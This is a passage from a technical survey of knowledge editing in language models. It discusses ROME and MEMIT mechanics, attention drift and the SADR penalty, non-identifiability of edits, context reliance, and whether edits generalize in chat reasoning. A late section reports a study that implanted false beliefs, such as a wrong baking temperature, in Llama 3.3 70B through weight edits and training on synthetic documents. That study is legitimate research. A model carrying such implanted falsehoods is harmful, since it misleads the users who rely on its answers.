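The LLaMA-3.2 results need extra caution. After ROME edits, the new answer's average probability was only about 0.02% in this model, compared with 87% in GPT-2 XL. A model hardly ever answers with a word that improbable, so the researchers may have measured the wrong token, such as the word without its preceding space. MLP layers 20 to 22 in LLaMA-3.2 also added more to the new answer's score, and the mask removed this rise too. At least in this model, some later MLP layers seem to support the new answer instead of simply continuing to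 supply the old one.

An edited layer can also gain influence because its output grows. The model rescales the residual stream before passing it to each component, so a longer output from one layer leaves a smaller share for the others. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, call this "importance hacking". They added up the lengths of the component outputs in Llama-3-8B on Wikipedia text. Layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the total before editing, 7% after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and almost 40% after 10,000 MEMIT edits. The layers that MEMIT edited together accounted for 85%.

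Edits can succeed without such growth, though. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty on changes to the matrix and stopped optimizing each target vector as soon as the new answer ranked first. The layers' shares then stayed close to those in the unedited model, and efficacy after 10,000 edits was 88.8%, compared with 49.7% for standard MEMIT. These shares are averages over ordinary text, so an edited layer may still dominate at the subjects whose facts it changes, especially when the target vector is oversized.

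### Restraining the heads that drift

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured attention weights to find out why edits spread to other facts when the edited subject appears in the prompt. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, GPT-J may also place the pyramids there if the prompt has just mentioned the tower.

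One study compared each head's attention weights at the last token before and after ROME edits. The more the weights had changed, the more probable the new object was on prompts where it was wrong, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 in two tests. The length of the edited hidden state was a much poorer predictor, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.31. Running the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers reduced the probability of the wrong answer by 54% in one test and 90% in the other. Changes in attention therefore cause much of the new object's spread to prompts where it is wrong.

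Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty while ROME optimizes the target vector. It applies to any head that attends to the subject's last token more strongly than any head in the same layer did before the edit. For the set H of these heads, the penalty is

L_SADR = Σ_{h∈H} KL(A_h ‖ A′_h)

where A_h and A′_h are the head's attention weights from the last token before and after the change. The table shows the results in per cent. The first two columns give the share of prompts on which the new object was more probable than the old one, and the last two the share on which the correct answer was more probable than the new object:

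| | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Same subject, different relation | Different subject, after the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 20.9 | 17.7 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.6 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.4 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 9.4 | 9.5 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 99.9 | 99.5 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.9 | 47.7 | 58.5 |
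| GPT-NeoX-20B, unedited | 17.0 | 17.6 | 83.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, ROME | 99.9 | 98.8 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.1 | 34.9 | 35.0 |

If edits depended on extreme attention to the subject, penalizing it should make many of them fail. Success on the edit prompt drops by at most 0.2 points. (A penalty doesn't rule out every increase, so some drift may remain.)

In GPT-J, SADR repairs about 60% of the damage to other subjects but only 23% of the damage to the same subject's other facts. This makes sense if the edit has changed the content of the subject's vector as well, as when changing Messi's native language also gave him a Chinese football club. Even a normal amount of attention to the subject will pick up such a change.

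Wang and colleagues also made 100 edits to GPT-2 XL with the gradient through the attention weights switched off, so the edits could not be optimized to attract attention. The new answer still reached a probability above 95% in about half of the cases. In the other half, it beat the old answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 98.4% for ordinary ROME. Capturing attention thus seems to help with facts that are hard to edit, but many edits succeed without optimizing for it. Attention could still shift as a side effect of the new vector. Ruling this out would require holding the attention weights at their original values while testing the edit prompt itself, but the researchers did this only for prompts about other facts.

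Editing attention directly works less well. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of one attention layer, allowing each weight to change by at most 0.001. The edited model said the Eiffel Tower is in Rome when given the edit prompt, but the change did not carry over to paraphrases, as a ROME edit does.

### What happens when the signal weakens

Whether or not attention shifts, ROME does replace the old value for the edit key itself. Now suppose a new prompt produces a key with retrieval weight φ, and the old matrix would have returned about the same value for both keys. The edited layer then returns

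Ŵk ≈ (1 − φ)Wk* + φv*

At φ = 0.3, 70% of the old value remains, so the old answer can return from the edited layer itself, as well as from other layers or late attention heads that carry it.

Suppose the old value gives "Seattle" a lead of 1, other parts of the model give it a lead of 2, and v* gives "Paris" a lead of 10. If these effects simply add up, the lead of "Paris" is

10φ − (1 − φ) − 2 = 11φ − 3

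The edit fails once φ falls below about 0.27. Erasing the fact from the other parts of the model would make the lead 11φ − 1, and the edit would hold until φ fell below about 0.09. The fact would be replaced only in a third case, where those other parts favoured "Paris" by 2. The lead would then be 11φ + 1, so the new answer would win even on a prompt that did not trigger the edit at all.

As with renamed subjects, a larger v* makes the edit hold at lower weights but also strengthens "Paris" where it doesn't belong. Raising the lead from 10 to 20 lowers the threshold from 0.27 to 0.14. SADR makes the opposite trade-off, protecting other facts but losing about three points on paraphrases.

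Activation steering clearly outweighs the old fact rather than replacing it, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Cao and colleagues adjusted attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL whenever a detector classified a prompt as concerning the edited fact. The model gave the new answer on 98% of edit prompts, compared with only 3% when they made the same kind of adjustment to MLP outputs. Since the old fact is still in the weights, the model gives the old answer whenever the detector misses a prompt.

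The masks offer the closest comparison for ROME and MEMIT. In GPT-2 XL, weakening one layer with a mask brought back the original top prediction in more than three quarters of cases. If the edits had replaced the facts throughout the model, it should often have given no clear answer or kept giving the new one.

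## What editing one prompt can guarantee about other prompts

An edit prompt specifies how the model should complete one sentence. Keys, target values, token positions and layers help explain why the edit can fail on other prompts, but Ye and colleagues point to a more general obstacle. Many models would complete the edit prompt equally well, and nothing in the edit favours those that also answer other prompts correctly.

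### Different rules for one edit

One edit in the EVOKE benchmark changes where the musician Spike Hughes comes from, replacing London with Philadelphia. Ye and colleagues note that an edit of this kind is ambiguous. The model could learn to change one fact about the subject, or to give the new answer whenever the subject appears. The table adds a third rule that fits just as well:

| Rule | "Spike Hughes originates from" | "The profession of Spike Hughes is" | "Max Mosley originates from" |
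|---|---|---|---|
| Change only Hughes's origin | Philadelphia | musician | London |
| Answer "Philadelphia" whenever Hughes appears | Philadelphia | Philadelphia | London |
| Answer "Philadelphia" whenever the prompt asks for an origin | Philadelphia | musician | Philadelphia |

Optimizing the answer to the edit prompt can't distinguish these rules, so which one the model learns depends on the method's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions over others. In Ye and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning and ROME both succeeded on every edit prompt, but fine-tuning put the new object ahead of the correct answer on 92% of prompts about other subjects, far more often than ROME did.

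The argument comes from Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, who apply it to language models in general. A model q matches a distribution of texts p perfectly if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is zero:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

A text that never occurs under p adds nothing to this sum. If no text in p begins with a certain prompt, q can continue that prompt in any way and still match p perfectly. The continuation is non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data from p would not determine it. In an edit, p contains only the edit sentence, so the continuation of almost every other prompt is undetermined.

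Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer trained on strings such as "aabb", which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. When given prompts that already break the second rule, such as "abaa", the model still made the numbers match 43.7% of the time. Two other models, which had received additional helpful or misleading training on such prompts, reached the same loss on ordinary strings but followed the first rule at very different rates.

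The same freedom is visible in ROME's formula. Any update of the form

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)gᵀ, with g·k* = 1

returns the target value for the edit key. Another key k receives the fraction g·k of the planned change. Suppose k* = (1, 0) and k = (1, 1). Then g can be (1, t) for any t, and the fraction for k is 1 + t. With t = 0, k receives the whole change, and with t = −1 it receives none. ROME settles the matter by choosing g in proportion to C⁻¹k*, which limits the disturbance to ordinary keys. This is a sensible preference, but it doesn't follow from anything in the edit about Spike Hughes.

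### What the argument rules out

Fitting the edit prompt can't guarantee a correct answer on other prompts, but a correct answer may still be likely. The small transformer often extended a rule even though doing so didn't lower its loss. An edited model starts with far more useful tendencies because it has already learned how facts relate to each other.

The argument also does not explain why edits fail more often than ordinary learning does. Pretraining data also omit most possible prompts, yet language models handle many new prompts well. Explaining a particular failure still requires identifying why the method produced that update rather than another that fits the edit prompt. The learning rate is one factor, since lowering it reduced overfitting even though the edit prompt and the loss stayed the same.

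Some guarantees are possible for a specific editing method. After a ROME edit, for example, the model gives the same answer as before to any prompt whose keys all have a retrieval weight of zero. The bounds on whitened similarity are also conditional guarantees. But for prompts that the edit does affect, the guarantee covers only a vector in one layer, not the model's answer.

Including more prompts in the edit also narrows the possibilities. After an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, *K-Edit* (2025) adds further edits, such as one that completes "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" with "Akshata Murty". This raised GPT-J's accuracy on multi-step MQuAKE questions from 8.1% with MEMIT to 14.5%. Accuracy was still 11.5% when the added edits left out the connections needed for the test questions. About half of the gain therefore extended to connections that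 the added edits didn't cover. This result is consistent with the identifiability argument but doesn't follow from it.

### A fact tied to the text before it

*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* proves that one particular preference can make a fact depend on its context. The proof considers a simplified transformer with one attention layer, trained on one text for one gradient step. Almost all the attention goes to a relevant token p and a context token q, which receives δ times as much attention as p. The vocabulary is very large, and each of the two tokens already favours a few other words with a score of r. The theorem sets r to about 1/√(1 + δ²) and the learning rate η between 1/(1 + δ²) and 1.

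The model adds up the two tokens' vectors in proportion to their attention and scales the sum to length 1. The gradient step then ties the new word to this mixture. These are the approximate scores of the new word and of the old words linked to p:

| | New word | Old words linked to p |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, context present | 0 | r/√(1 + δ²) |
| After training, context present | η | r/√(1 + δ²) |
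| After training, context removed | η/√(1 + δ²) | r |

With equal attention to both tokens (δ = 1), r is about 0.71. At a learning rate of 0.8, the new word scores 0.8 and the old words score 0.5 when the context is present, so the model predicts the new word. Without the context, the new word's score falls to 0.57 and the old words' score rises to 0.71, so the model reverts to the old association.

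The proof has a small gap because it doesn't compare the new word's score with those of the old words linked to q. With the context present, the old words score δ/(1 + δ²). If δ = 2 and η = 0.3, which the theorem allows, they score 0.4, which is higher than the new word's 0.3. Raising the lower limit on η to δ/(1 + δ²) whenever δ exceeds 1 closes the gap.

The upper limit on η matters more, because above 1 the new word scores highest even without the context. A second gradient step acts much like a larger first step, since the new word's probability is still close to zero after the first. In the example above, two steps would give the new word a score of about 1.13 without the context, well above 0.71. The theorem shows how reliance on context can arise, but in the model it assumes, further training would remove that reliance.

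### Passages in real models

In real models, the reliance lasts longer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on passages from AKEW, a dataset whose passages each contain several facts, and asked about the facts in order. Answers about facts late in a passage scored up to 56% lower on word overlap and 38% lower on similarity of meaning than answers about facts at the start. The decline was similar after 10, 20 or 30 training steps. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, it was steeper in the larger models.

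The model recovered when the researchers restored the preceding text. That text did not contain the answer, so the model was not simply copying it. But related text can make an answer more likely even in an unedited model, so testing an unedited model with the same text would show how much of the recovery depends on the edit.

Training on each sentence separately should also have removed the dependence on earlier sentences, but it improved recall of later facts only slightly, worsened recall of early facts and did not remove the overall decline. The researchers suggest that isolated sentences lose necessary information, such as whom "he" refers to. Later facts may also be harder to learn or ask about.

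Their own method, COIN, provides stronger evidence. It keeps the passage whole but adds a penalty when the model's predictions from the full preceding text differ from its predictions from the last few tokens:

L_align = average over t of KL(P(· | x₁, …, x_t) ‖ P(· | x_{t−k+1}, …, x_t))

Here k is 5 or 10 tokens. In the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced the drop in word overlap from 41.8% to 22.9%, so reliance on distant context seems to cause a good part, but not all, of the decline.

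### From a gradient step to a closed-form update

ROME computes its weight change from a formula instead of training on a passage, but the algebra is closely related to that of the gradient step in the simplified transformer. That step adds a rank-one change to the output matrix. If x is the normalized mixture during training and x′ is the normalized mixture at test time, the new word receives a fraction x·x′ of its original boost. This fraction equals ROME's retrieval weight when the vectors have length 1 and the identity matrix replaces C. Removing the context token lowers the fraction to 1/√(1 + δ²).

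However, the limits on η don't apply to ROME. ROME optimizes the target value until the new answer is probable, then writes the full value in one update, so an edit can be strong enough to still work when the retrieval weight falls. ROME also averages the key over many prefixes instead of using one passage. The ROME failure most similar to the theorem's occurs when a single-token subject starts the prompt. The corrected edit works when a prefix comes before the subject but mostly fails without one. More often, ROME edits fail because a prompt adds text, whereas the theorem concerns missing text.

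Editing in individual facts instead of passages also doesn't guarantee better recall. The researchers converted AKEW's facts into separate subject–relation–object edits and installed them with AlphaEdit. The edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.7 on completing sentences about the passages, compared with 51.8 for ordinary fine-tuning and 60.2 for COIN. The researchers attribute the poor result to conflicts between facts from the same text. An editing method that avoids context reliance may therefore still fail to generalize for other reasons.

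### Ordinary questions in a chat

Most tests of two-step reasoning ask a model for the answer straight away. Ye and colleagues instead put the two-step questions from EVOKE into each model's standard chat format, as if an ordinary user had asked them, with no instruction to reason step by step. For the edit about Spike Hughes, the question was "What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from?" and the expected answer was cheesesteaks.

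Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded the answers from 0 to 5. An answer got full marks for factuality if it clearly used the new fact and drew the right conclusion from it. It got zero if it relied on the old fact, rejected the new one or was empty. Human raters who graded 100 answers agreed closely with these scores (correlation 0.88). The table shows average factuality, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

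| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

Scores were low without editing, so the edits caused the improvement. After Qwen3.5-9B was edited with ROME, 56.7% of answers received full marks and 24.2% received zero, so the model usually either used the new fact properly or didn't use it at all.

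Some successful answers also contain errors. A MEMIT edit changed the country of Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland. When asked for the official languages of the station's country, Qwen3.5 correctly listed German, French, Italian and Romansh, but it also placed the station in the canton of Aargau, which was not part of the edit. After an edit changed the original language of the Spanish play *Mariana Pineda* to Tamil, the model called it a Tamil epic poem.

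These scores can't be compared directly with the completion results, which show only how often the new object outranked the correct answer. A correct answer can outrank the new object and still be improbable. The chat test also simultaneously changed the format, the scoring and the opportunity to write before answering.

Ye and colleagues attribute the results to composition. If the edit supplies Hughes's city and the model already knows the city's food, a model that is good at combining facts can connect Hughes to that food. They point out that scores rise with the models' general ability. But there are only four models, and even the one with half a billion parameters reached 49.6 with ROME, three quarters of Qwen3.5's score. Much of the effect therefore seems to need only modest reasoning ability, though stronger reasoning may help.

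### Broad knowledge or a restated question

The chat results may mean that edits generalize better than the usual tests suggest, and that the new fact is available wherever the model needs it. Alternatively, the model may first write something like "Spike Hughes is from Philadelphia", which is close to the edit prompt, so even a narrow edit can produce the new object. Once "Philadelphia" is in the text, the model can answer the rest of the question from what it knew before the edit.

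The readings make different predictions:

| Test | The fact is broadly available | The model restates the question |
|---|---|---|
| Same chat question, one-word answer | About the same success | Much less success |
| Edited fact comes second, steps written out | Success | Success if the model writes the subject's name |
| Edited fact comes second, one-word answer | Success | Mostly failure |
| Task that depends on the fact without asking for it | Success | Failure unless the model happens to state the fact |

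Ye and colleagues found that after ROME edits, Qwen3.5 worked through the first fact and then the second in 81.3% of its correct answers. In most of the rest, it gave the final answer immediately, sometimes explaining it afterwards. This fits the restatement reading, but the unedited model also reasoned in steps in 75% of its correct answers, which means much of the pattern is how the model normally writes.

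If editing didn't change how often the model tried to answer in steps, and the unedited model was equally accurate either way, the rise from 75% to 81.3% gives a rough estimate that, after the edit, answers without steps succeeded about 70% as often as answers with them. If these assumptions are close to the truth, restatement isn't always necessary. However, the questions make silent reasoning relatively easy because they name the edited subject, and the one about Hughes even contains the exact words of the edit prompt. The edited fact also comes first, so the model doesn't have to recall it in layers above the edit.

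Comparisons of direct answers with written steps offer more support for restatement. The table combines multi-step results from *MQuAKE* and *K-Edit*, as accuracy in per cent:

| | Direct answer | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Falcon-7B, unedited | 38.1 | 43.3 |
| Falcon-7B, MEMIT | 5.9 | 12.6 |

Writing out the steps more than doubles GPT-J's accuracy after ROME edits but doesn't improve the unedited model's. Explicit steps therefore help the model use the edited facts, not only reason in general. Even with the steps, ROME reaches only half of the unedited model's accuracy. Some of these questions depend on as many as four edits, and each edit has to work in whatever wording the model produces.

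*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an especially clear example of a narrow edit that supports longer reasoning. The method changes only the stored vectors that a model looks up for short sequences of tokens, so an update can act only when one of its sequences appears in the text. On multi-step questions from MQuAKE, the method did about as well as fine-tuning when the model answered directly, but almost three times as well as the best competing method when the model wrote out its steps. Cai and colleagues suggest that the written steps activate the updated vectors. Turning off the updates partway through an answer would test this directly.

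Models can also combine facts without writing out the steps under some conditions. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as whom a fictional character married and where the spouse was born. The models could combine two such facts when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Storing the first fact in lower layers and the second in higher ones did not help. But the models often succeeded without written steps when one fact was new and the other came from pretraining. EVOKE's two-step questions have this easier form, so models can be expected to answer some of them without written steps.

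Edits generalize worst to tasks that never ask for the edited fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit to try to give Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery or an estimate of the bakery's maintenance budget. The edits largely failed to influence its answers, even though there was no limit on their length. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact worked much better, except when the fact was blatantly implausible.

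This test is also harder than Ye and colleagues' because Slocum and colleagues implanted detailed stories, which they had to break into many separate AlphaEdit edits, and edits about the same subject can interfere with one another. Even so, the results favour restatement as the main explanation for success in chat. A question about Spike Hughes's city leads the model to name the city, but a request for oven code is much less likely to make it state the usual baking temperature in the words of the edit.

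The cleanest test would repeat the chat experiment with the same edits and questions but require an immediate one-word answer. It would be more informative if it used the questions that He and colleagues sorted by whether the edited fact comes first or second. If edits to the second fact succeed when the model writes out its steps and fail when it answers immediately, restatement is the better explanation.

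Restating the question doesn't guarantee success either, because the edit must still work in the model's own wording and the model must keep to the new answer. In one of Ye and colleagues' zero-score examples, Qwen3.5 first stated the edited fact, then retracted it and answered from the original fact. *CRANE* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that reason about images. When an edited fact contradicts the picture, the model can reject the fact in its written reasoning even though the edit is correctly stored.
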